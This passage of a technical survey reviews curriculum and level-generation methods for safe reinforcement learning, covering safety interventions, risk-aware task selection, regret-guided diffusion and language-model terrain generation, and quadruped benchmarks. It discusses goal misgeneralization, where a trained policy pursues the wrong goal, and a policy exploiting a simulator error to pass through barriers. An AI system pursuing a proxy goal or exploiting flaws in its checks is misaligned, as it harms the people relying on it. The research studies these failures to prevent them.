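The timid learner satisfies any limit on stepping into water, but its regret is high because it never reaches the goal. A regret-based generator could therefore keep selecting levels where this happens, although more practice wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) instead tightens the constraints gradually during training, so that the learner can master the task before it has to meet the strictest limits.

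### Rescuing the learner during training

A limit on the final policy does not prevent accidents while the policy is still learning, which matters if training continues on a physical machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called CISR, in which a teacher chooses safety interventions instead of levels. Each intervention moves the learner to a safe state when it gets too close to danger.

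The learner could come to rely on these rescues, so CISR limits both the rescues and the failures the teacher doesn't prevent. If the two limits add up to no more than the number of failures allowed in the original task, any policy that meets both also meets the original limit without the teacher. The teacher learns when to switch interventions by training a series of learners and comparing their final results.

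Turchetta and colleagues tested CISR on a grid world with slippery movement and on Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. In the grid world, the learned curriculum first moved rescued students back one step so they could still explore far enough to find the goal. It later sent them back to the start, which was more like the consequences of failure in the original task. Students trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with any single intervention or with none.

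In Lunar Lander, the learned curriculum prevented almost all crashes during training but did not consistently make the final policy more careful. Students with the curriculum crashed 1.6 times on average during training, compared with 1,228.8 times for students without interventions. Their final policies failed in 10.5% of tests, compared with 7.9% for students without interventions. When the students had noisy sensors, the failure rates were 10.5% and 11.8%, respectively.

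### Starting with safe tasks

A curriculum can also reduce accidents through its choice of tasks. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), which has three stages:

1. It favours tasks on which the learner currently incurs little safety cost.
2. Once the typical cost is below a threshold, it favours tasks with high rewards.
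3. Once the typical reward is high enough, it moves towards the tasks that the designer cares about, while requiring both a low cost and a high reward on every task it offers.

A maze with a hazardous area between the start and the target goals shows most clearly why the first stage is needed. An earlier method, CURROT, moves the goal closer to its target whenever the learner earns enough reward. Because CURROT ignores safety cost, it places many early goals inside the hazardous area. The learner then either drives through the hazard or avoids it and fails the task. SCG instead moves the goals along a safe corridor at the side.

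Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in this maze and in two simulations with laser-style distance sensors. In one, a car drives to a goal, and in the other, the robot pushes a box to a goal. Every method used the same constrained learning algorithm, so the comparison isolates the choice of tasks. The acceptable safety cost was zero.

SCG's final policies had zero cost and the highest median success rate in all three environments. In each environment, SCG also had the fewest violations during training of any method that achieved this. CURROT matched its final results in the maze, but with many more training violations. A version of CURROT that subtracted the safety cost from the reward did well in some maze runs but was unreliable elsewhere. Because it combined reward and cost into one number, it could not prioritise safety at one stage and performance at another.

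Prioritized level replay did poorly on both safety and success. However, the comparison used the original version, which scores levels by the size of the value-estimate errors and which Koprulu and colleagues consider unsuitable for tasks with continuous parameters. The result therefore provides little evidence about Robust PLR or ACCEL, and none about a generator that uses exact regret.

When the researchers removed SCG's first stage in the box-pushing task, several runs produced final policies that still entered hazards. Unlike the CISR results, this is some evidence that a safety-aware curriculum affects the final policy as well as the training. But it comes from five simulated runs per version, and SCG does not guarantee any particular level of safety. SCG may also take a while to find safe tasks if the initial ones are all dangerous.

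### Can regret include safety cost?

Koprulu and colleagues measure accidents during training with a quantity called constraint violation regret:

Σ_l max( E[cost in episode l] − D, 0 ).

If the limit D is zero and the expected costs of three episodes are 3, 1 and 0, the constraint violation regret is 4. It differs from the regret that PAIRED and ACCEL are designed to maximise because it compares the learner with a fixed limit instead of the best policy, and it ignores reward. A robot that never moves has no constraint violation regret if standing still is safe. A curriculum can also keep this regret low by offering safe tasks, since the measure counts only violations on the tasks that the learner attempts.

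Regret could cover both reward and safety by comparing the learner with the best policy that respects the safety limit. But suppose a shortcut through a hazardous area earns 0.9 and the best safe route earns 0.7. A learner that takes the shortcut would have a regret of −0.2, so the generator would avoid the level that exposes the learner's dangerous behaviour. Adding a penalty for exceeding the safety limit would fix this, but the designer would have to decide how large to make it, which is the same decision as how heavily to penalise a fall on the ice.

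### Optimising the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk can serve as a training objective as well as a test measure. For a share α of episodes,

CVaR_α(G) = E[ G | G ≤ q_α(G) ],

where G is the return and q_α(G) is the threshold below which the worst share α of returns lie. If many returns are tied at the threshold, the calculation includes only enough of them to make up the share.

With 1% ice and the original returns, the best choice depends on α:

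| Share α | Go fast | Go slowly | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | Stop |
| 2% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Go slowly |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 | Go fast |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0 | Go fast |

At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and at 1% it gives the same answer as maximin. In between, it lets the designer set how cautious the robot should be, but the right setting depends on how common ice is. CVaR also depends on the reward, so a designer who sets too small a penalty for a fall will still get a reckless robot.

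Low returns and harm also don't always coincide. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) trains policies for robots that drive around and pick up objects, and counts collisions and timeouts separately. The risk-aware policies performed about as well overall as the ordinary ones. But according to the paper, the tasks combine several rewards, which can hide risk-aware behaviour.

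*Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses CVaR to choose tasks instead of changing the policy's objective. Its method, RACGEN, runs two curricula at once. The main one starts with easy tasks and moves towards those the robot will face in use. The auxiliary one targets tasks whose returns fall into the worst share α, and includes them more often than they would naturally occur. α starts at 100%, so the learner can master ordinary tasks first, and is then lowered.

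The researchers tested RACGEN on tasks drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme cases much more often than a bell curve does. The learner had to steer a point through a door whose position and width varied in one test, and land a spacecraft under varying gravity and wind in the other. RACGEN had the highest average return in the door task, where prioritized level replay did no better than training on the target tasks from the start. In the landing task, its return was above −46 in almost every setting, the best result for difficult conditions, though other methods had higher returns in some of the easiest settings.

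Koprulu and colleagues measured returns, not crashes, and they point out that RACGEN does not optimise risk, although giving up some reward in easy settings for better results in difficult ones resembles caution. The learner still maximises its average return, but on a mixture with more difficult tasks. It also receives the gravity and wind as inputs, so practising in strong winds can improve its landings there without making it more cautious in calm weather. A robot that cannot detect ice could not limit its caution to icy ground in this way.

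RACGEN also doesn't check whether a higher return is possible. If no policy can land in a storm, the auxiliary curriculum will still favour storms because their returns are low, as a failure-maximising generator would. A method called ADD comes closer to combining the two ideas. As Ovinnikov and colleagues describe it, ADD learns how returns vary on each level, derives a regret signal from their CVaR, and uses that signal to guide a trained generator. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) instead orders generated scenarios to improve a statistical guarantee that the policy is safe.

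### When the policy learns the wrong goal

Even if the reward penalises harm heavily enough, a policy may learn a different goal that earns the same reward on nearly all training levels. For example, if pedestrians almost always keep clear during training, a robot that heads straight for its destination earns about as much as one that also watches for people. The two behave differently only on the rare levels where somebody steps into the robot's path.

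Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this problem, known as goal misgeneralization, in which a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, and only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can show which it has learned.

Their first theorem shows why ordinary training may not correct the mistake. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels can reveal the wrong goal, and training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal on every level. If a share β of the levels the policy meets in use can reveal the wrong goal, and pursuing it there lowers the return by more than C, the policy's average return in use can be more than βC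 below the best possible.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one out of every 200 training mazes, and training comes within 0.01 of the best average return. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so training may produce this policy. If the cheese is never in the corner when the policy is in use, the mouse may fail almost every time.

Minimax regret rules this out if the policy can observe the whole level, because it then guarantees a near-best average return on every mix of levels, including one where the cheese is never in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies whose maximum regret is close to the lowest possible have this guarantee. If the generator falls short of the highest regret by up to δ at equilibrium, the policy's permitted shortfall grows only from ε to ε + δ.

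They tested these predictions in three sets of mazes. The first was the set with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels, which could teach the mouse to collect them for their own sake. The share of levels that could reveal the wrong goal ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

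With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the wrong goal unless levels that could reveal the mistake made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes, or 1% in the dish mazes. When it pursued the wrong goal, it still moved competently and often went to the empty corner or the dish. Robust PLR and ACCEL usually selected the revealing levels more often than they occurred naturally. In the corner mazes, both methods trained the mouse to find the cheese when only 1% of levels were revealing.

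In the dish mazes, when revealing levels were very rare, domain randomisation performed worse after 1.5 billion training steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

ACCEL did best when a program calculated the highest possible return on each level. It was then robust in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 could reveal the wrong goal. The methods failed more often with the practical estimate of regret, which subtracts the learner's current return from the highest return seen so far on the level. In the key mazes, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. A learner rarely earns a high return by chance in a maze with few chests, so the estimate was too low.

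The methods also had trouble when revealing levels were too rare for random sampling to find often. ACCEL's edits could copy such a level but could not create one from an ordinary level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let edits move the cheese freely, ACCEL found revealing levels even if the original training distribution contained none. The designer therefore needs a level space that includes the revealing situations and a way to reach them, but does not need to list what the policy might misunderstand.

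Selecting levels for low return instead of high regret failed altogether. In the corner mazes, unsolvable levels made up around 80% of the buffer in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

None of these mazes contained a hazard, and the mouse could see the whole maze, so the mazes did not test whether the policy would slow down when it was unsure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume the reward is correct on the revealing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases.

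## Which hazards can a generator produce?

A generator can produce only the hazards that its level space can describe and its simulator can reproduce. Regret affects which of those hazards the generator selects but does not add new ones. Even a hazard inside the level space may be too rare for random sampling to find. Newer generators search larger spaces by steering a diffusion model or having a language model write levels as code. Neither approach ensures that a level could occur in reality, so some researchers also tie generated levels to real data.

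### A warehouse robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carries boxes between shelves, and its designers worry about a spill, a pedestrian hidden by a shelf and a failing laser scanner. They might describe these hazards with nine numbers:

| Hazard | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Spill | Position in the aisle, width, friction |
| Hidden pedestrian | Place where the person steps out, time of stepping out, walking speed |
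| Failing scanner | Start of the failure, duration, share of laser beams lost |

This level space includes levels where the scanner fails just as a pedestrian steps out beside a spill. But it has none where a box falls from a shelf or a second pedestrian is in the aisle. The pedestrian walks at a constant speed and never stops or turns back. The scanner can lose beams, but it can't report a plausible wrong distance, as a real one might when a beam hits a mirror.

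The simulator's physics excludes other accidents. If the simulator lowers friction only while a wheel touches the spill, the robot will never skid on wet wheels after leaving the spill. Adding more parameters for the spill would not produce this accident, because the simulator does not model wheels staying wet.

Minimax regret has the same limits because it takes the maximum only over levels in the level space. A policy could have the lowest possible maximum regret across all settings of the nine parameters and still collide with the second pedestrian.

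Designers can choose the parameters more systematically by starting from a hazard analysis, as *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) does. For each hazard, its method builds a detailed simulation of the robot and its workspace and adds a failure, such as a blocked sensor. It then generates thousands of variations in lighting, camera position, human pose and sensor noise. The data is meant for training models to recognise danger, but the same list of hazards could define a level space. The levels would then leave out any hazard that isn't in the analysis.

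### One level in a million

Suppose an accident requires very low friction where the robot brakes, a pedestrian who steps out within its stopping distance, and a scanner failure at that moment. If each condition holds in 1% of random levels, independently of the others, all three hold in one level in a million (0.01³). A program would need to sample about 3 million levels for a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling for Learnability, which draws 5,000 random levels per search in JaxNav, would find one about every 200 searches. Prioritized level replay could not help until random sampling had produced the first example.

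If the conditions were equally common in real warehouses, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would meet this combination about every 100 days. It could well happen more often, because people come to clean up spills. A sampler that draws each parameter independently does not reproduce such connections.

Editing levels, as ACCEL does, can be much faster. Suppose each edit redraws one of the three conditions at random, and the program keeps the edit if the score rises. Finding the full combination then takes about 550 edits on average: 100 for the first condition, 150 for the second and 300 for the third. The later conditions take longer because more edits fall on conditions that already hold. Editing is this fast only if every added condition raises the score. If the robot copes well with any two of them, the score doesn't rise until all three hold, and editing loses most of its advantage.

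Another option is to reward novelty. Cho and colleagues' method, CENIE, models the situations and actions the learner has already experienced and favours levels that have high regret and offer unfamiliar experience. Mead and colleagues' DEGen narrows the search by building each level while the learner explores it.

### ADD: steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into examples that resemble its training data, removing a little noise at each step. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, use one to generate levels. Their method, ADD, works as follows:

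1. Before the learner starts, the program trains a diffusion model on random levels. The maze experiments used 10 million of them.
2. To make a new level, the program starts from noise. At each denoising step, it also nudges the level in the direction that raises estimated regret.
3. The learner trains on the finished levels.
4. A second network, the environment critic, learns from the results to predict the learner's returns. The program uses these predictions to steer the next levels.

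If θ_t is the partly noisy level at denoising step t, the direction of the step comes from

∇ log u_t(θ_t) + ω · ∇ Regret_t(π, θ_t).

The first term comes from the diffusion model and leads towards levels like those in its training data. The second leads towards higher regret, and the weight ω sets its strength. With perfect estimates, the program would produce each level with a probability proportional to

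u(θ) · exp(ω · Regret(π, θ)),

where u(θ) is its probability under random sampling. This distribution strikes a balance between high average regret and variety, which should prevent the generator from building the same level over and over.

With ω = 10, a level with a regret of 0.9 becomes about 8,100 times as likely relative to a level with no regret. If the one-in-a-million warehouse accident had that regret and all other levels had none, it would appear in 0.8% of levels. The falling box would still never appear, because its probability under random sampling is zero. Even the warehouse accident might be hard to generate in practice, because ten million random levels would contain only about ten examples, and the critic's training data might not include the learner attempting any of them.

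### The return-distribution critic

Steering requires knowing how regret would change if the level changed slightly. The scores in PAIRED and prioritized level replay cannot provide this, because they come from finished episodes. ADD's critic takes the level itself as input and gives a probability for each of a set of possible returns. The estimate of regret is

Regret ≈ CVaR_α(Z) − E[Z],

where Z is the predicted return. CVaR here means the average over the best share α of outcomes instead of the worst. As α shrinks, it approaches the highest return that the learner could get.

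The table shows this estimate for a level that the best policy always solves, assuming that success earns 1, failure earns 0, α is 10% and the critic predicts accurately.

| Learner's success rate | Average of best 10% | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate is exact until the success rate drops below α, and then it falls to zero. Like the older scores, ADD therefore does not favour a solvable hazard that the learner has no chance of surviving yet. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no tight bound on the estimate's error and that the critic always lags slightly behind the policy. They also prove that a balance point between learner and generator exists, but not that training reaches it.

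On 12 test mazes, agents trained with ADD solved 85% of attempts after 250 million steps, compared with 72% for ACCEL. Without the regret term, the diffusion model scored 63%, about the same as domain randomisation, so the improvement came from the regret term. ADD also had the highest average on the two-legged walker's six courses, at 149.6. However, Chung and colleagues started ACCEL from random terrain because they considered an easy start to be prior knowledge, and starting from random terrain had lowered ACCEL's average in the original experiments.

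ADD's walking terrain became easier during training because random terrain was too hard for the learner. With every other method, the learner's average return on its training levels stayed at or below zero. After training, the critic can steer the generator towards levels where the learner would earn a chosen return. At the hardest setting in the mazes, the generator removed every path to the goal, which shows why it matters to steer by regret rather than by low return.

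### Eurekaverse: terrain written as code

Designers no longer need to describe every level with the same short list of numbers if a language model writes programs that generate the levels. *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to parkour for a four-legged robot. Each program produces a grid of ground heights and eight points for the robot to reach.

1. The language model GPT-4o writes a varied set of terrain programs from a task description and one example. A simple check rejects terrain that is too high or has height differences that are too large.
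2. Eight copies of the policy train in parallel, each on its own set of terrains.
3. The system tests all eight on every terrain generated so far and usually continues from the best one.
4. The language model revises the terrains that the best policy trained on. Its instructions include the policy's success rate and rewards, and facts about the terrain such as its largest height difference.

The system repeats this cycle five times. Each time, the language model uses the success rate and rewards to choose whether to make the terrain harder, easier or just different. This feedback is not regret, because it includes no estimate of how well a better policy could do on the same terrain.

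Liang and colleagues tested the policies on 20 simulated obstacle courses that the language model had not seen. On average, the Eurekaverse policy reached nearly two more goals than one trained on terrain designed by experts. When the language model received no feedback and always had to make terrain harder, performance improved at first and then declined. A full run took about a day on eight graphics processors and cost about $15 in language-model fees.

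The researchers then compared the Eurekaverse policy with one trained on expert-designed terrain, using a real Unitree Go1 robot on boxes, gaps, ramps and stairs. They ran ten trials on the stairs and ten at each difficulty of the other obstacles. The Eurekaverse policy was generally more successful. It jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high, exceeding the robot's length and height respectively. The other policy often triggered the motors' power protection and damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers stopped those trials early. This suggests that better training terrain can reduce harm to the robot, but the comparison involved only one alternative policy and did not count falls or hard impacts separately.

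A grid of heights cannot represent overhangs, soft ground or moving objects. The robot still crossed a yoga ball, kept its footing while people threw objects at it, and jumped a gap that widened as it approached. It also climbed stairs flanked by chairs and railings, which had never appeared in simulation. Liang and colleagues suggest that training with artificial camera noise and chances to recover from mistakes helped. A policy can therefore sometimes cope with hazards its generator cannot produce, although the yoga ball, thrown objects and widening gap were demonstrations without reported success rates.

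*FCTS* (2026) gives the language model more specific feedback, including where the policy failed, how the attempt ended and what state the robot was in. In a test on reconstructed real terrain, its policy completed a route on which two comparison policies stopped early.

### Dreaming in Code: changing the rules as well

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* introduces DiCode, which lets a language model change more than the layout. For each new level of the survival game Craftax, the model writes code that sets the starting situation, some of the rules and the goal. DiCode chooses which earlier level to build on by learnability, p(1−p), rather than by regret.

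DiCode's learners reached an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative. The return fell to 42.82 when the language model could set only the goal, and to 41.12 when it received no information about the learner or earlier levels. The benefit therefore came from reshaping levels to suit the learner. Choosing earlier levels at random lowered the return only to 46.44, but it cut success against one late-game enemy from 14.7% to 0.6%.

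A language model may not be essential for this. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 46.70 on Craftax with a fixed set of rules, compared with DiCode's 45.88 with a medium-sized language model and 48.55 with a large one. Its program lists tasks from the game's achievements and starts the learner with progress it has made before. It scores most tasks by multiplying their learnability by the value of the achievements they could unlock. But the rules depend on detailed knowledge of the game's recipes, floors and prerequisites.

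A warehouse has no such complete list. A language model might suggest a hazard that the designers forgot, such as a falling box, which would extend the level space. The simulator would still have to work out what happens next. DiCode runs on a fixed game engine, so its language model can reconfigure the world but cannot add new physics. Similarly, a language model could add a spill to a simulated warehouse, but not the spill's effect on the robot's wheels if the simulator cannot represent wet wheels.

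### When high regret is not realistic

Regret compares the learner with the best policy in the simulator, and that policy may exploit a simulator error. For example, if the simulator checks for collisions too rarely, a fast robot can pass through a thin barrier. The best possible return then includes this shortcut, so a robot that drives around the barrier has high regret. The more accurately a regret-maximising generator estimated regret, the more it would favour thin barriers, and training would reward the robot for driving into them at speed.

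Other levels may obey the laws of physics but never occur, such as one where a pedestrian steps out from behind a shelf at the speed of an Olympic sprinter. But designers cannot discard every level missing from their records, because recorded robot data contains few dangerous events. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how robots respond to risk, points out that staging such events is unsafe or impractical, so it uses generated video instead.

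Driving logs have the same gap. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that steering a generator towards danger may make it produce only a narrow set of rare cases. It also says the field still lacks standard ways to measure how realistic these cases are and how many kinds of rare event they cover.

### Tying levels to real data

Wang and colleagues' Grounded Curriculum Learning also limits what the generator can build. It mixes a reference set of "real-world" maps into PAIRED's regret-based curriculum. A network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each reference map into 32 numbers and rebuild the map from them. A trained generator then chooses 32 numbers for each new map, so its maps tend to resemble the reference maps.

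Training only on generated maps lowered the success rate from 81.85% to 76.36%, about the same as the 76.16% without a curriculum. The autoencoder had still learned from the reference maps, so resemblance to those maps alone was not enough. But the "real-world" maps and the test maps both came from the BARN map generator, so the 5.5-point difference measures the value of practising on maps like those in the test. Wang and colleagues also ran the policy on a physical robot, where it sometimes failed, but they did not report a success rate.

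A follow-up paper, *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), added a simulated four-legged robot that crosses rough ground under low obstacles. Its success rate was 79.21% with reference levels and 74.10% without them. The levels standing in for reality were again computer-generated. The navigation results are identical to those in the earlier paper, so only the four-legged test is new evidence.

Yu, Xu and Liu (2025), in *ADEPT*, used natural terrain. Their method blends earlier training levels with a diffusion model, giving the most weight to those where the policy's success rate s is close to a target s̄:

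w = exp( −(s − s̄)² / σ² ).

The constant σ controls how quickly the weight falls as s moves away from the target. This signal is not regret, and an impossible level gets a low weight as long as the target is well above zero. In simulated off-road driving, the policy trained on generated natural terrain succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 43% for artificial terrain selected by the same rule and 67% for natural terrain selected adaptively from a fixed collection. Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage of generating terrain over choosing from existing maps partly to better control over difficulty.

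The test terrain may have favoured the natural maps. In the method's predecessor, *Adaptive Diffusion Terrain Generator for Autonomous Uneven Terrain Navigation* (2024), the 3,000 training maps and the test maps came from the same collection. Yu and colleagues also sent a real wheeled robot on three outdoor runs of about 1.3 km each, but they ran no comparison policy. The robot needed manual help with a sharp turn at a road crossing.

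When only a few real levels exist, *DRED* (2024) generates more that approximate their distribution. AlignADV alters recorded traffic scenes to stay close to reality. Both approaches make unrealistic levels less likely, but they also make it harder to generate hazards unlike anything in the original data.

Some of the strongest evidence for training in varied, realistic scenes comes from robots that handle objects. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), a policy trained on three hand-made scenes succeeded 96.7% of the time in those scenes but only 36.0% in generated ones. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) reports that training in generated scenes raised success on a real robot from 21.7% to 75.0%, across 240 trials in total. The policy that scored 21.7% had only imitated demonstrations, so the gain combines the effects of reinforcement learning and the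 new scenes.

*SimFoundry* (2026) builds simulated scenes from video of real ones and then varies the objects, the scene or the task. Average success on real robots rose by 17% with object variations, 21% with scene variations and 40% with task variations. Simulated and real performance correlated at 0.911 across seven tasks, which is direct evidence that the simulator was realistic enough to compare policies. The variations preserve the ways a robot can use each object, so they add everyday variety and are unlikely to include a failing sensor or a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

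## Do the methods work on legged robots, vehicles and other simulated machines?

Regret-based methods can help simulated legged robots, but training on easier terrain sometimes helps more. In the main comparison, ACCEL did better than uniformly random terrain on all five robots. Robust PLR was clearly better on only two, and PAIRED had no consistent advantage. A simple curriculum that makes terrain harder after each success did slightly better overall than ACCEL. There is little evidence on cars, and the leading work on drones and robot arms uses signals other than regret to choose training levels.

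### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Earlier tests on simulated robots, such as JaxNav's wheeled robot and ReMiDi's four Brax bodies, each compared only a few methods. Gilewicz and colleagues ran fourteen curricula on five four-legged robots in MuJoCo. The robots were Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot and W01-TEK, which was built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology. The eight terrain parameters had these ranges:

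| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Slope | 20° downhill to 18° uphill |
| Stair height | 8 cm down to 5 cm up |
| Stair width | 15 to 60 cm |
| Height of smooth bumps | 0 to 10 cm |
| Spacing of smooth bumps | 20 to 100 cm |
| Trench width | 0 to 6 cm |
| Block height | 0 to 6 cm |
| Block width | 15 to 60 cm |

The lengths scale with the robot's size. A separate difficulty setting flattens a level but keeps the same features. At quarter difficulty, for example, a 12° slope with 4 cm trenches becomes a 3° slope with 1 cm trenches.

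In each attempt, the robot follows commands for its speed and turning rate. It succeeds if it never falls and finishes at least one metre from where it started, again scaled to its size. It has fallen if its trunk drops below 60% of its standing height or tilts too far. An attempt lasts 6 seconds, or 15.6 seconds for Spot, which is slow for its size.

Every curriculum trained the same kind of policy for the same number of simulator steps, 300 million for W01-TEK and a billion for each of the other robots. Episodes used only to score levels counted towards this budget, so ACCEL's policy on Go1 learned from 786 million of its billion steps. The steps of PAIRED's antagonist did not count, so PAIRED could simulate twice as many steps as the other methods. The benchmark comprised 350 training runs, five for each combination of curriculum and robot.

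Gilewicz and colleagues tested the finished policies on random levels at quarter, half and full difficulty, and on a held-out set of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks. Some of the held-out levels went beyond the training range, with upward steps of up to 8 cm and trenches up to 20 cm wide.

For each robot and each of the four test sets, the top group contains the curriculum with the best average and every other curriculum whose average is not significantly lower. There are 20 top groups in total.

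### Raising the difficulty after success

One of the fourteen, Terrain-CL, adapts a curriculum that Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2021 and that has become standard practice for legged robots. It works as follows:

1. The program draws 256 random terrains and keeps them for the whole training run. Each starts at a random difficulty between 0 and 50%.
2. Thirty-two copies of the robot practise on each terrain.
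3. If at least half of them succeed, the program raises the difficulty of that terrain by 10 percentage points.
4. If fewer than half succeed and the robots have covered, on average, less than half the distance they were told to, the program lowers the difficulty by the same amount.
5. Once a terrain passes 100%, the program resets it to a random difficulty.

Terrain-CL does not need to estimate regret or keep a buffer of stored levels. Its rule tends to keep each terrain near the difficulty where about half the attempts succeed, which is also where learnability is highest. If a terrain is impossible at full difficulty, robots can still get useful practice on an easier version.

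However, the rule requires a scale from easy to hard, which regret-based methods don't need. For a walking robot, the scale can be how rough the ground is, but it is less obvious how to grade pedestrians by difficulty.

### Who was in the top groups

The table shows how often each curriculum was in a top group.

| Curriculum | Top groups out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Terrain-CL | 13 |
| ACCEL | 11 |
| ACCEL, scored by learning progress | 7 |
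| Randomisation at mixed difficulty | 7 |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 7 |
| ACCEL with edits that also make levels harder | 5 |
| Robust PLR, scored by learnability | 5 |
| PAIRED with edited levels instead of a learned generator | 5 |
| Randomisation on easy levels only | 4 |
| ACCEL with harder edits, scored by learnability | 4 |
| PAIRED | 1 |
| Robust PLR | 0 |
| Uniform randomisation | 0 |
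| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 0 |

These counts can favour erratic methods. On W01-TEK's quarter-difficulty levels, PAIRED with two-way cloning averaged 70.3% and still made the top group because its results varied so much between runs that the shortfall was not statistically significant. Randomisation on easy levels averaged 90.2% with little variation but missed the group because the leader was reliably one point better. The tests also don't correct for the large number of comparisons.

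Gilewicz and colleagues also rescaled the success rates on each robot from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, then averaged the middle half of the results. On held-out terrain, Terrain-CL scored only slightly higher than ACCEL (0.89 versus 0.87, with overlapping uncertainty ranges), and ACCEL did better on Go2 and Spot.

### Easy terrain or well-chosen terrain?

ACCEL starts from easy levels and then selects and edits them, so its success could come from the easy start or from the selection and editing. In the two-legged walker experiments, the easy start accounted for about 60% of its lead over PLR. The quadruped benchmark includes two controls that make terrain easier without choosing levels by any score. One draws every level at 10% difficulty, and the other draws each level's difficulty at random between 0 and 100%.

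The table shows success rates, in per cent, for the two robots on which the curricula differed most clearly.

| Curriculum | Go1, quarter difficulty | Go1, full difficulty | Go1, held-out | Barkour, quarter difficulty | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 34.9 | 3.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy-only randomisation | 61.6 | 13.2 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Mixed-difficulty randomisation | 61.2 | 15.8 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
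| Terrain-CL | 62.3 | 19.1 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 8.3 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Robust PLR, scored by learnability | 45.1 | 10.3 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 16.0 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 4.1 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

Robust PLR samples the same levels as uniform randomisation but replays those with high scores. On Go1's quarter-difficulty levels, this selection raised the success rate by 11 percentage points, while making all the levels easy, with no selection, raised it by almost 27. On Barkour, the gains were about 13 and 39 points, respectively.

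The easy-only policy did better on Go1's full-difficulty levels too, not just on the quarter-difficulty levels, which are close to the 10% difficulty it trained on. It solved 13.2% of the full-difficulty levels, against 3.9% for the policy trained on that kind of terrain. Most full-difficulty levels are probably so hard that a policy learns little from them early in training. In the ATLAS experiments, too, much of the benefit of regret-based selection disappeared once the sampler produced fewer hopeless levels.

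Selection mattered more on held-out terrain. Robust PLR and easy-only training both gained about 8 points over uniform randomisation there on Go1, but on Barkour Robust PLR gained almost 15 and easy-only training gained 6. Easy-only training also scored well below Terrain-CL on Go1's held-out terrain (38.6% against 45.8%), although the two were nearly equal at quarter difficulty, so robots trained only on gentle ground apparently learn to walk well but not to climb.

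ACCEL beat easy-only training on held-out terrain for all five robots, by 2 to 10 points. Some of that lead comes from including harder levels. Compared with mixed-difficulty randomisation, ACCEL was 3 to 6 points ahead on four robots and slightly behind on W01-TEK. This modest lead is the benchmark's best evidence that choosing and editing levels improves on training with a sensible range of difficulties. The benchmark did not test editing without a score, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the score.

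Gilewicz and colleagues also measured each policy's robustness on the 25% of quarter-difficulty levels that were hardest for it. On Go1, policies trained with Terrain-CL succeeded in 60.9% of these attempts, compared with 50.1% for ACCEL and 27.4% for uniform randomisation. The curricula with the best averages generally also did best on these levels, except on Spot, so their higher averages did not come from sacrificing performance on hard terrain.

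### Positive value loss against learnability

In JaxNav, learnability was a much better score than positive value loss, but the quadruped results are less clear. Using learnability in Robust PLR raised average success on held-out terrain for each of the five robots, with the largest gain on Barkour, from 37.0% to 45.2%. In the version of ACCEL with harder edits, the same change lowered held-out success for four of the five robots.

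One possible reason is that the value estimate here could use the grid of ground heights, while in JaxNav it often had too little information to distinguish easy levels from hard ones. Better value estimates should make positive value loss more reliable, but the benchmark did not vary the network's inputs to test this. The benchmark also only approximated Sampling for Learnability, putting the learnability score into PLR's buffer instead of rebuilding the list of levels from a large random sample.

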